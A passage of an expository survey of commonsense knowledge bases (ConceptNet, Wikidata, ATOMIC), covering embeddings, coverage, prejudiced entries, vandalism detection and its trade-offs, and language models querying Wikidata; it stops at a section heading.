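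By the mid-2010s most language software represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that related words lie close together. Programs usually learned embeddings by predicting words from their neighbours in large amounts of text. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which Speer and colleagues described in the 2017 paper, combines the graph with word2vec embeddings trained on 100 billion words of Google News and GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web pages.

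The combination relies on a technique called retrofitting, which Manaal Faruqui and colleagues published in 2015. It looks for new positions that stay near the old ones but bring linked words closer together, by making this quantity as small as possible:

Ψ(Q) = Σᵢ [ αᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

Here q̂ᵢ is the old position of word *i*, which came from text, and qᵢ is its new position. The inner sum runs over the words *j* that the graph links to word *i*. The number αᵢ sets the penalty for moving word *i* away from its old position, and βᵢⱼ sets the penalty for the distance between words *i* and *j*. Numberbatch takes βᵢⱼ from the weight of their link in ConceptNet.

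Suppose two words sit at 0 and 6 on a line, with one link between them and all penalties equal to 1. Counting the link once, the quantity to minimise is q₁² + (q₂ − 6)² + (q₁ − q₂)². The minimum is at q₁ = 2 and q₂ = 4, so each word moves a third of the way towards the other. A word that never occurred in the text has no old position, so its αᵢ is 0 and it is placed at the weighted average of its neighbours. Numberbatch uses this method to give positions to rare words and to foreign words that Wiktionary links to English ones.

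Retrofitting tends to pull everything towards heavily linked words such as "person", so the team subtracted the average position afterwards. They then aligned the two sets and merged them into lists of 300 numbers.

In one standard test, people rate how closely pairs of words are related, and their ranking is compared with the program's. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Numberbatch scored 0.87 on a large set of common words, 0.81 and 0.83 on two other sets, and 0.60 on rare words, higher than the other embeddings compared on every set. The ConceptNet website also reports leading results within and across languages at SemEval 2017, a competition for language software.

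The team also tested Numberbatch on 374 analogy questions of the type once used in American college admission tests, such as "fire is to hot as ice is to cold". It answered 56.1% correctly, compared with 48.6% for word2vec and about 57% for the average college applicant. An older system by Peter Turney had also scored 56.1%, but it took nine days of web searches. With so few questions, Numberbatch's true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 61%.

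The graph made no measurable difference on the Story Cloze Test, the test closest to everyday reasoning. Each item gives four sentences of a simple story and two possible endings, one of which makes sense. People get almost every item right, and guessing gives 50%. Numberbatch scored 59.4%, while LexVec, a set of embeddings made from text alone, scored 59.9%. Both used a crude method that picks the ending whose words are most closely related to the story, so the graph might still help with a better method. The results suggest that the earlier gains came from information about which words go together.

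That fits the way retrofitting works, because the formula includes the weight of a link but not its label. A link from coffee to mug pulls the two words together just as a link from coffee to espresso would, so the embeddings don't record that a mug holds coffee. People can still correct the graph and rebuild the embeddings, but they can no longer read what the embeddings contain.

### A verbal IQ test for young children

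Four researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago compared ConceptNet with children by giving it the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a commercial test for children up to about seven. They announced preliminary results in 2013 and gave the full account in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015). They queried ConceptNet 4 through AnalogySpace with fewer than 500 lines of their own code. One of the team, a psychologist, marked the answers using the official guide.

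The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers invented all the examples here. Scores are for a child who has just turned four, and the average child gets 10 on each subtest.

| Subtest | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Guess the thing from clues: you can see through it; it is square and you can open it | 7 |
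| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, and software has no age, so the team calculated scores for several ages. Scored as a four-year-old, the system had a verbal IQ of 100, which is average. Scored as a five-year-old it had 88, and as a seven-year-old 72. The result also depended on the choice of subtests. The official score uses three of the five. The system's three weakest subtests put it at the 21st percentile of four-year-olds, and its three strongest put it at the 79th.

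Comprehension, which some descriptions of the test call a measure of common sense, consists mostly of "why" questions. For these the program accepted only answers with relations such as Causes, UsedFor or MotivatedByGoal. This worked when the reason was simply a purpose. Asked why we have refrigerators in our kitchens, it answered "store food", and for showers it answered "become clean". Asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, it answered "box". Asked why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, it answered "cut", which is close, but it came from a triple about what knives are used for, not about the risk that a knife may cut the person holding it.

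Confusion between word senses caused some of the strangest replies. Splitting the question about shaking hands into "shake", "hand" and "shake hand" produced the top answer "epileptic fit". Using only "shake hand" produced "thank", "flirt" and "meet friend". The language tools also turned "saw" into "see", so the question of what a saw is used for got an answer about eyes. The clues "has a mane if it is male", "lives in Africa" and "a big yellowish-brown cat" led to the guesses dog, farm, creature, home and cat, in that order.

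Some of these failures did not come from the knowledge base. The statement that eyes are for seeing is correct, and the fault lay in the software that read the question. AnalogySpace also used only about 22,000 of ConceptNet's roughly 275,000 concepts, so it could not use some facts that ConceptNet contained. A better program would probably have scored higher with the same data. Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, since no child would guess "farm" from a description of a lion. The differences between subtests are more informative. The system did well on questions that called for a definition or a shared category, and badly on those that called for combining clues or explaining something.

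### How much of the graph is common sense

The number of triples is a misleading measure of coverage. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English triples in ConceptNet 5.7 and found that about 90% were taxonomic or lexical. Taxonomic triples place things in categories, as in (mango, IsA, fruit), and lexical triples concern words, such as synonyms. The remaining 340,000 or so describe how things behave, what they are for and what people want.

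Researchers building a new commonsense graph wanted to reuse the suitable part of ConceptNet. They removed statements with a weight of 0.5 or less, which a trial had shown to be unreliable, along with dictionary material, categories, loose associations and geographical facts. Paid workers then checked a random tenth of each remaining relation. Three relations, including CapableOf and HasProperty, needed further checks to remove invalid statements and prejudiced descriptions of people. The researchers kept 172,000 triples, about 5% of the English total.

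The 5% understates the amount of common sense in ConceptNet, because the team deliberately left out statements that language models could already supply, including ones most people know, such as that a mango is a fruit. The figure measures how much of the graph was still worth having in 2020. The remaining statements were mostly sound. In a comparison of four collections, judges accepted 88.6% of a sample from ConceptNet's commonsense portion.

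The links are also spread thinly. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) found 0.83 distinct concepts for every triple, compared with 0.29 in a standard extract of WordNet, so many concepts appear only once or twice. In a random sample of 4 million triples in all languages, over a million used RelatedTo, which means only that two terms have some connection, while just 2,146 used CapableOf.

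This matters for reasoning because a program can chain two triples only if the end of one is the beginning of another. In the sample, only about 6% of the concepts appeared in both positions. The share in the full graph must be higher, since sampling removes connections, but a program that follows links will still often reach a dead end.

Shen and Kejriwal also trained embeddings on the sample and examined how the embeddings represented negation. Triples about what people desire were almost indistinguishable from triples about what they do not desire. A separate program could learn to tell them apart, but software that relies only on how close the embeddings are would treat "people want this" and "people don't want this" as much the same.

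### Prejudice in the entries

Asking the public for common knowledge also collects some people's false beliefs about others. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for such statements in ConceptNet 5.7. They searched for 329 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions, found more than 100,000 triples, and turned each triple into a sentence. The triples included (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing).

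Two automatic classifiers then sorted the sentences. One judged whether the tone was positive or negative, and the other judged whether a sentence made the group look good or bad, which the researchers call regard. For each group they calculated the share of statements that were not neutral:

O⁻ = 100 × (negative statements about the group) ÷ (all statements about the group)

They used the same formula for positive statements, because flattering generalisations are also stereotypes. In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative in tone, and 3.4% were positive or negative in regard. In GenericsKB, a collection of sentences from websites, the rates were 36.5% and 38.6%. For some groups in ConceptNet, though, up to 17% of the statements showed negative regard.

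These percentages are rough. When paid workers labelled 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements, the tone classifier missed about three quarters of those the workers considered prejudiced. The regard classifier caught about 70% of them, but two thirds of the statements it flagged were ones the workers had not labelled prejudiced. The workers also often disagreed with each other. The study firmly establishes that prejudiced entries exist, but is less reliable on how many there are.

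Mehrabi and colleagues then examined COMeT, a language model trained on triples to generate new ones. They tested a version trained on ConceptNet. Its output included the claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty, and roughly a quarter of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard. ConceptNet may not be the only cause, because the underlying language model had already been trained on a large amount of text.

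To test whether cleaning the data would help, the researchers removed every triple that either classifier had marked as positive or negative and retrained the model. Human judges rated 60.5% of the new model's statements as neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. By the classifiers' measures, neutrality improved by less than one percentage point. Such a filter removes anything that sounds good or bad, probably including true statements that the model needed.

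The ConceptNet team had meanwhile found a different source of offensive entries in the definitions taken from Wiktionary. A dictionary can explain that a word is an insult, what it means and where it came from, but the graph reduced this to a link between the insult and an ordinary word. Someone who looked up the ordinary word could then get a list of slurs. For version 5.8, the developers used Wiktionary's labels, such as "offensive", to leave out these definitions, and they manually listed other links to exclude. The change had no significant effect on their language benchmarks.

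This filter seems to have done less harm because it relied on labels that human editors had attached to particular meanings. But it works only where such labels exist. Robyn Speer, who led the development of ConceptNet 5, could also check the results by eye only in English.

### ConceptNet in 2026

The latest release appears to be version 5.8, from 2020. Many users stayed with version 5.7, which the ConceptNet wiki dates to April 2019. The sample record on the project's website still referred to 5.7 in December 2025, and PyKEEN, a software library for machine learning on graphs, offers 5.7 as a ready-made dataset.

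The limited evidence on maintenance suggests that the project is inactive. A directory page, awesome.facts.dev's *conceptnet5*, says the code last changed more than two years before the page was compiled, but gives no date. Some interest remains. The same page says about 3,000 users have bookmarked the code, slightly more than the 2,800 listed on the project's own commonsense page on GitHub in September 2024, and at least one Python package for reading version 5.7 was updated in June 2026. In 2019 the website and its programming interface were handling over 250,000 queries a day, and entries that used ConceptNet's data had won language competitions. No comparable figures are available for recent years.

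Anyone can still download the graph, read an entry and trace it to its source. Correcting an entry is harder. The website advises people who want to add a term to edit Wiktionary, since a future version could import the term from there. But editing Wiktionary doesn't correct a false sentence that a volunteer typed in 2001. In 2020 Speer invited readers to report bad entries by email and expected to fix them quickly, but that depends on someone continuing to rebuild the graph.

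## Wikidata: a factual database that anyone can edit

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers edit, much as they edit Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, hosts it, and the German organisation Wikimedia Deutschland does most of the development. It opened in October 2012 as a central store for the links between Wikipedia's language editions and began to hold facts a few months later.

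A correction to ConceptNet takes effect only when someone rebuilds the graph, whereas Wikidata shows both corrections and harmful edits immediately. Wikidata is therefore a good test of whether open editing can keep a very large shared knowledge base reliable.

### One entry, part by part

Wikidata gives every topic a page called an item, with its own identifier. Barack Obama's is Q76. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, in *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, used this item in 2016 to explain the structure. The top of the page holds a name, a short description and alternative names, all of which editors can supply in hundreds of languages. Below them are the statements. Each statement is a triple, whose middle part is called a property, and editors can attach further details to it:

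| Part | Example from Obama's page | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | (Barack Obama, position held, President of the United States of America) | Gives the fact |
| Qualifiers | start time: 20 January 2009; replaces: George W. Bush; series ordinal: 44 | Add details or limit when the fact holds |
| Reference | imported from: Simple English Wikipedia | Gives the source |
| Rank | normal | Marks a value as normal, preferred or deprecated |

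This design avoids two of ConceptNet's problems. A qualifier can give the conditions that a bare triple leaves out, and identifiers separate things that share a name. For instance, Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, while the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. Ranks let editors mark a value known to be wrong as deprecated instead of deleting it, although in 2016 editors seldom used any rank except normal.

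Editors can add statements freely, but they have to discuss a new property before anyone creates it. Many properties have constraints, which are rules about how to use them. The property "capital", for example, should normally have one value per territory. The software warns editors about a broken constraint but doesn't block the edit, because some countries have more than one capital. It does block values of the wrong type. The property "official website" accepts only a web address, so an editor can't enter a date there but can still enter the address of the wrong website.

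### Size and editors

By October 2026 Wikidata had more than 123 million entries, counting items, properties and dictionary words. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* puts the number of items alone at over 120 million. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, lists 25,203 recent contributors in May 2025, when there were about 117.5 million items, or roughly 4,700 per contributor. Contributors can't regularly read most of these items, and automated programs imported a large share of the data from other databases.

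The total is also a poor guide to what Wikidata covers. According to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), about a third of the items describe scholarly articles. The most common property is "cites work", which links one publication to another. Editors and programs had used it more than 313 million times by October 2026, equivalent to almost a fifth of the 1.65 billion statements Wikidata held in early 2025.

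### How much of it is common sense

Wikidata mostly holds facts about particular people, places, works and publications. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), a comparison of knowledge sources, describes it as a graph of notable entities and counts only a small extract from it as common sense. That extract comes from Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, who filtered the database in three steps:

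1. They kept statements that link two general concepts. That houses have rooms may be common sense, but the number of rooms at Versailles is not. Wikidata has no reliable marker for the difference, so they used capital letters and dropped every item whose English name contained one.
2. They kept concepts whose names appear in ordinary English more than about once per million words. "Storage" passes easily, while "noma", a disease, does not.
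3. They took the 50 most common properties among the remaining statements and discarded six that were technical or specific to a science. They matched the other 44 to ConceptNet's relations, and removed specialist concepts such as "protein".

This left 101,771 statements out of 1.1 billion, or less than 0.01%. About 71% only place one thing in a category, as in "a saxophone is a woodwind instrument". There were 2,469 statements about what things are for and 651 about causes. Wikidata had no counterpart for ConceptNet's relation between an action and the goal behind it.

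The filter is crude. It drops any concept without an English name and keeps some of Wikidata's internal bookkeeping. But even if it missed nine out of ten commonsense statements, the true share would still be below 0.1%. The researchers did not measure the extract's accuracy, leaving that to later work.

They did suggest a use for the extract. In a puzzle from a test of reasoning, a hidden object is either a toaster or a correction tape dispenser, and it isn't a kitchen tool. This is easy for a program that knows toasters are usually found in kitchens. But the extract contains no statements about location, because that property was too rare among general concepts to reach the top 50. A program would have to infer the answer from another fact, such as a statement that a toaster is a kitchen appliance.

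Only 2,386 statements in the extract also appeared in ConceptNet. The comparison required identical wording, so the real overlap is probably larger, but the two collections have different strengths. Ilievski and colleagues also pointed out that particular facts can imply general, commonsense ones. A program given millions of facts like Obama's birth in Hawaii could infer that every person has exactly one birthplace. Other general facts have no natural place in Wikidata. Editors can record a minimum or a maximum number, for example, but in 2020 they had no qualifier for a typical one, such as a spider's eight legs.

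The editors did not prioritize common sense either. Between December 2017 and May 2020, the extract grew to 2.4 times its size, while Wikidata as a whole grew to 2.7 times its size.

### How often people damage it

Researchers have compiled two large collections of Wikidata edits and labelled the vandalism in them. Both leave out edits by automated programs. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) describes the larger one.

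| Collection | Period | Human edits | Labelled as vandalism | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | October 2012 to October 2014 | 24.0 million | 103,205 | 0.43% |
| 2016 | October 2012 to June 2016 | 82.7 million | 198,147 | 0.24% |

The labels come from "rollback", a tool that lets trusted editors undo vandalism quickly. A manual check found that 86% of the labelled edits were vandalism. It also found vandalism in about 1% of the edits without a label. Other editors had undone this vandalism by hand or missed it. That 1% amounts to some 800,000 edits, far more than the number labelled. If the estimate is right, the true share of vandalism was about 1.2%, or five times the figure in the table. The 1% estimate rests on only about ten cases in a sample of 1,000, so it could easily be off by half.

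In 2014, tools that help people make many small edits quickly were adding large numbers of harmless edits, so the falling share of vandalism doesn't mean that vandals lost interest. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) reports that by early 2017 Wikidata was receiving over 6,000 human edits an hour and that 0.1% to 0.2% of them were malicious, which is about 6 to 12 an hour.

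These vandalism figures can't be compared directly with the 2002 audit of Open Mind Common Sense, which judged what was in the collection. They count changes, many of which another editor soon reversed, and they leave out false statements imported in good faith.

### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Volunteers can't read every edit, so they use software to pick out suspicious ones. The detector that Heindorf and colleagues built in 2016 uses 47 signals. Some concern the edit itself, such as swear words, odd capital letters or a long run of the same character. Others concern its context, such as whether the editor has an account, how much they have edited before and, for people without accounts, which country they are in. The program runs these signals through many decision trees and averages the results to score each edit.

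Someone then has to choose a threshold above which an edit counts as suspicious. Three numbers describe the result:

- Recall is the share of bad edits that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good edits that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged edits that are actually bad.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The 2016 detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.991.

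That sounds almost perfect, but it says nothing about how rare bad edits are. At one threshold the 2016 detector caught 98.8% of the vandalism and wrongly flagged 9% of the good edits. If *p* is the share of edits that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]

Here is what the formula gives for 100,000 edits, first with 0.2% vandalism and then with 7%, the share that reviewers found in a sample of Wikipedia edits:

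| | 0.2% bad (Wikidata) | 7% bad (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 200 | 7,000 |
| Bad edits flagged | 198 | 6,916 |
| Good edits flagged | 8,982 | 8,370 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 45% |

On Wikidata, a reviewer would go through about 45 false alarms for every real case, even though the detector is no worse than in the Wikipedia column. Good edits are so much more common that a small fraction of them outnumbers all the bad ones. The detector is still useful, because reviewers would check about 9,200 edits instead of 100,000 and miss only two or three bad ones. But if the software automatically reversed every flagged edit, it would undo thousands of honest contributions.

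PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall, reflects this problem. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of bad edits, here about 0.002. The 2016 detector scored 0.491, far better than guessing but well short of a perfect 1. Heindorf and colleagues estimated that software could safely reverse up to 30% of vandalism without human help.

### Detectors after 2016

The 2017 contest made the task more realistic. Programs received more than 10 million edits in the order people had made them and had to score each one almost immediately, whereas the 2016 detector could wait until an editor finished a series of changes to the same item. The winning program had a ROC-AUC of 0.947 and a PR-AUC of 0.458.

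Much of the drop from 0.991 came from one batch of edits. On 19 June 2016 a highly reputable editor used an automatic tool to make 1,287 slightly incorrect edits, which someone later rolled back. These edits made up almost 12% of the "vandalism" in the test, although they look like an honest mistake. When Heindorf and colleagues left them out, the winner's ROC-AUC rose to 0.988 and its PR-AUC to 0.517. A trusted person with a fast tool can therefore do more damage in a day than the usual vandals, who made about 160 of the labelled edits a day in those two months.

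The contest entries performed very differently at their standard thresholds. One caught 77% of the bad edits, but only 1.1% of the edits it flagged were bad. The organisers' version of the 2016 detector caught just 15% of the bad edits, but 78% of the edits it flagged were bad. Accuracy, the share of all edits classified correctly, would be a useless measure here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

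All the programs detected vandalism better in names and descriptions than in statements, the part of Wikidata that other software relies on for facts. The winner's PR-AUC was 0.634 for names and descriptions and 0.364 for statements. Vandals often put insults or nonsense into a name, which software can recognise from the words alone, but in a statement they are more likely to enter a plausible falsehood.

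In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) turned every edit into text so they could judge statements better. Their program replaces Wikidata's identifiers with English names and adds a word for the type of change. For example, a change to Bulgaria's anthem becomes a short line containing "change", "Bulgaria", "anthem" and the old and new values. A language model trained on about 100 languages uses this line to estimate how likely other editors are to reverse the change. A second program combines this estimate with information about the editor and the edit.

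The system's ROC-AUC was 0.924. Reviewers using it would have to check 29% of edits to find 99% of the bad ones, compared with 55% for ORES, the detector then in use on Wikidata. The new system also did better than ORES on a smaller set of 755 edits labelled by an experienced editor.

The score of 0.924 is directly comparable only with the score for ORES. It doesn't show that detectors had become worse since 2016, because the newer study counted edits that other people had reversed for any reason, excluded those made with special tools, and used a sample in which bad edits were much more common than on the live site. The system still ignores changes to qualifiers and ranks. About 9% of the identifiers had no English name, so the model received the word "unknown" instead.

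Its improvement was also greatest for English text, where the need is smaller. Editors revert changes to text in other languages more than twice as often, and vandalism in those languages stays online more than twice as long.

### A wrong answer from Siri

In 2017 someone vandalised the Wikidata item for Bulgaria. When iPhone users asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the country's national anthem, it answered "Despacito", a pop hit at the time. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount the case, citing a 2020 book on Wikipedia's history.

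This mistake was harmless, and most users would have noticed it. A false criminal conviction or date of death would be more serious and harder to spot. But because the knowledge was written down, an editor could find the false statement, see who had added it and replace it. Siri's answer evidently depended on that statement, and such dependence is one of the two conditions for an inspectable substrate.

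In 2016 Heindorf and colleagues proposed passing a vandalism detector's score along with each fact, so that a search engine or assistant could avoid showing a value that was probably vandalism.

### Newcomers pay for the errors

Vandalism detectors that use information about who made an edit tend to be biased against people without accounts. In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) compared the scores that harmless edits received. On average, the 2016 detector scored edits by people without accounts 311 times as high as edits by registered users. For ORES, the ratio was 133. In one case, two people entered the same fact, that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne, and the edit by the person without an account got a score 900 times as high.

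The detector had learned a real pattern. In its training data, 9% of edits by people without accounts were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of edits by registered users. But the other 91% were harmless, and they were treated as suspect from the start because other people without accounts had vandalized pages. This can damage the project in the long run, because newcomers whose edits are automatically reversed are much more likely to leave.

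Human reviewers were similarly biased against people without accounts. In a sample of 1,103 harmless edits, reviewers wrongly reversed 145. People without accounts made 103 of those 145, but the expected number would be about 17 if reviewers had treated everyone alike. The sample deliberately included many reversed edits, so it doesn't show how often reviewers normally make this mistake, but the difference between the groups is too large to be chance. Detectors learn from these decisions, so they also learn some of the reviewers' bias.

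To reduce it, the researchers built a detector that ignores the editor and looks only at the edit and the items involved. The correction had a cost:

| | 2016 detector | Detector without information about editors |
|---|---|---|
| Score ratio, no account to registered | 310.7 | 11.9 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.990 | 0.963 |
| PR-AUC | 0.547 | 0.316 |

The drop in ROC-AUC means that a random good edit outscores a random bad one 3.7% of the time, up from 1%. The fall in PR-AUC matters most for automatic reversal. The researchers could get nearly the same balance by keeping the old detector and lowering the scores of edits by people without accounts. This gave a slightly better PR-AUC, 0.340, but they thought it would be harder to explain to someone whose edit had been reversed.

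The 2025 language-model system reduces this trade-off but does not remove it. The version that used only the content of edits was the fairest one tested, and it did about as well as the version that used only information such as the editor's history. In earlier detectors, content alone had worked less well than such information. Trokhymovych and colleagues still chose the version that used both, because it caught more vandalism.

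### How sound edits produce contradictions

A knowledge base can become inconsistent without any vandalism. Wikidata's automatic filter marks edits that match certain suspicious patterns. In a set of about 7 million edits to links between items, it marked 4,030 for self-reference and 3,381 for an unexpected gender. Trusted editors rolled back only 3.5% of the first group and 18% of the second as vandalism. The rest were presumably a mixture of honest mistakes and legitimate exceptions, which pattern matching alone can't distinguish.

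A more serious problem is how Wikidata arranges things in classes. "Instance of" should link a member to its class, as in (Barack Obama, instance of, human). "Subclass of" should link a narrower class to a broader one that includes all its members. Ilievski and colleagues found that editors often used the two interchangeably. Partway through their filtering, they had 172,535 "subclass of" statements between general concepts and 141,499 "instance of" statements. Many of the "instance of" statements may be correct, since "surgeon" is an instance of a profession, but one like (happiness, instance of, positive emotion) could as easily have used "subclass of".

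An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose four editors enter these statements on different pages:

1. (Rex, instance of, terrier)
2. (terrier, subclass of, dog)
3. (terrier, subclass of, dog breed)
4. Dogs and dog breeds are disjoint, which means that nothing can be both.

The third statement should use "instance of", because terrier is a dog breed. As written, it makes every individual terrier a breed, so Rex is both a dog and a dog breed, which the fourth statement rules out. Someone reading Rex's page would see nothing wrong, and the faulty statement looks reasonable to anyone who reads "is a kind of" loosely.

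If Wikidata had entries for a thousand individual terriers, this one edit would create a thousand contradictions, and a single correction would remove them all. The number of contradictions is therefore a bad estimate of the number of mistakes. It is also a poor guide to how much work the repair would take, because a mistake high in the hierarchy affects everything below it, and correcting it may break statements that other editors have built on it.

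Checks on individual pages can't solve this. Since 2019 editors have been able to write schemas, which list the statements an item of a certain type should have. A schema for people can show that an item has no date of birth, but not that a class several links away is in the wrong place. Constraints have the same weakness when they test only one property at a time.

Software could in principle use the whole graph to find unlikely statements. Heindorf and colleagues trained a program on which properties usually occur together, so that it would flag (Steve Jobs, instance of, animal) because his entry already lists a citizenship, while entries for animals normally list a parent species or group. On its own, this method reached a PR-AUC of only 0.177. An earlier attempt to use unexpected combinations, in 2016, had not helped at all. The researchers attributed that failure to how loosely connected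 the graph still was.

### References and gaps

A reference lets readers check a statement, but it may not lead to independent evidence. One reference on Obama's Wikidata page in 2016 cited only the Simple English Wikipedia. Wikipedia also displays facts from Wikidata. If an error passes from a Wikipedia article to Wikidata and then to articles in other languages, the reference makes the error look better supported but only points back to the article where it started. References were also still too scarce in 2016 to help a detector recognise vandalism.

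Coverage varies with what contributors care about and what they can import easily. Entertainment and science are heavily represented, and in one study that Ilievski and colleagues cite, the class of paintings was more complete than the class of mountains. A missing statement is therefore ambiguous. If a person's item lists no children, the person may have had none, or nobody may have entered them. A program that assumes missing statements are false will make mistakes most often on the topics that volunteers have neglected.

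### Language models that look facts up

If a language model looks a fact up in Wikidata instead of answering from its weights, the user can inspect the statement behind the answer. For the question "Whom did Obama replace as president?", the steps would be:

1. Find the right item, Q76.
2. Find the statement that he held the position of President.
3. Read the qualifier "replaces".
4. Answer "George W. Bush" and link to the statement.

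Programs usually do this with SPARQL, a formal language for querying graphs. A query returns exactly the data it specifies, but the model has to use Wikidata's identifiers and match how editors arranged the information. A query for the president's predecessor will find nothing if it looks for a separate statement and editors put the name in a qualifier. As evidence that Wikidata can reduce factual errors in language models' answers, Trokhymovych and colleagues cite work that includes 2023 research on training models to translate questions into SPARQL.

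The Wikidata Embedding Project, which opened in October 2025, lets users search Wikidata without writing a query. Wikimedia Deutschland built it with the companies Jina.AI and DataStax. It represents Wikidata's contents as embeddings, so users can ask a question in plain language and find entries with a similar meaning, even if the entries use different words. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

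Searching by similarity makes it easier to find an item, but the closest match may be the wrong one. A search for Elvis Presley could return the album of that name instead of the singer. Similarity search is also unsuited to questions that require a complete list or a count, and a formal query is better for those. A model could use the embeddings to find the item and SPARQL to read its statements.

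Even then, the model's answer might come from its weights. For a famous fact such as Obama's predecessor, the weights and Wikidata give the same answer, so a developer would have to change the statement in a private copy of Wikidata to see which source the model used.

Access also depends on the query service. It uses a database program called Blazegraph, which has had no major update since 2015, when Amazon hired its developers. According to Bluerasberry, Wikidata turned away new projects and partners for ten years because the service could not handle more data. To reduce the load on it, the Wikimedia Foundation moved the scholarly articles to a separate query service, completing the split in January 2026. Editors still work on a single Wikidata, but a program that needs both articles and other facts has to query both services and combine the results.

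Bluerasberry, who discloses helping to develop a tool that relies on the scholarly data, called this too difficult in practice and knew of nobody using the separate service. In June 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation and Wikimedia Deutschland chose QLever, a faster program, to replace Blazegraph. They aim to move all queries to it by 30 June 2027.

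## ATOMIC: paid workers describe causes, effects and motives

ConceptNet and Wikidata mostly describe things, so they are little help to a program that must infer from "Alex paid Taylor a compliment" why Alex did it or how Taylor feels. In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) estimated that only about 1% of ConceptNet's triples concerned causes, motives or consequences. They built ATOMIC, a knowledge graph about everyday events and the people involved in them.

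The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, chose the events itself and paid workers to answer fixed questions about them, whereas Open Mind Common Sense had largely let volunteers choose their own subjects. It decided against extracting the knowledge from text, because how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Events with variables

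The team took 24,313 common phrases, called base events, from stories, books and lists of idioms. It replaced people with variables, so that "Alex buys Taylor coffee" becomes "X buys Y coffee". It left blanks in place of details that were too unusual, as in "X drinks ___ in the morning".

Variables show who does what, which the simple triple about the knife could not. In ATOMIC's format, that fact could be written (X holds a knife by the blade, xEffect, gets cut), where the "x" in the relation means the effect falls on X. Three workers checked which person each mention could refer to, since "X breaks X's arm" and "X breaks Y's arm" have different consequences. ATOMIC kept the readings that at least two workers accepted.

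*Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) later changed about 5,400 of ATOMIC's event phrases to correct their grammar or make them easier for software to analyse.

### One event, nine relations

ATOMIC has nine relations, each corresponding to a question about an event. Hwang and colleagues give these answers for "X gives Y gifts":

| Relation | Question | Answer |
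|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did X do it? | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What did X have to do first? | buy the presents |
| xAttr | What does X seem to be like? | generous |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | good about themselves |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | hug Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | gets hugged |
| oReact | How do others feel? | appreciated |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | open the gift |
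| oEffect | What happens to others? | they blush |

Each row becomes a triple, such as (X gives Y gifts, xNeed, buy the presents). "Others" can include people the event only implies, such as whoever presumably answers when X calls for help.

The answers are likely rather than certain, and they can conflict. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) lists three effects on X of putting trust in Y, which are that X "gets relieved", "stays faithful" or "is betrayed". All three are reasonable, but a program would need to know more about Y to choose between them, and the triples don't include how likely each one is.

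### Recruiting and checking the workers

Sap and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them more than $12 an hour. Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each could give up to four answers. They wrote in their own words, because learning a long list of categories would have slowed them down and limited what they could express. For some questions, they first had to decide whether the question applied. "X sees X's house", for instance, has no consequences for anyone else.

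ATOMIC contains 877,108 triples, about 36 per event. Roughly 521,000 connect an event to another event, 213,000 to a mental state and 143,000 to a description of X.

The team removed unreliable workers, both by hand and with software. It then had other workers check the answers for 100 events, and they judged 86.2% of the answers valid. The figure was highest for X's feelings, at 95.2%, and lowest for X's character, at 78.4%. A single action may be weaker evidence of a person's character than of their feelings.

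This check measures agreement among people on the same website, who may share assumptions that others do not. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional differences within India, criticises resources such as ATOMIC for presenting culture-dependent knowledge as universal when the people who supplied it were mostly Western. In one ATOMIC triple, for example, X needs to dial 911 before calling the police, which is right in the United States but wrong in Germany.

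### ATOMIC 2020 and what gets in the way

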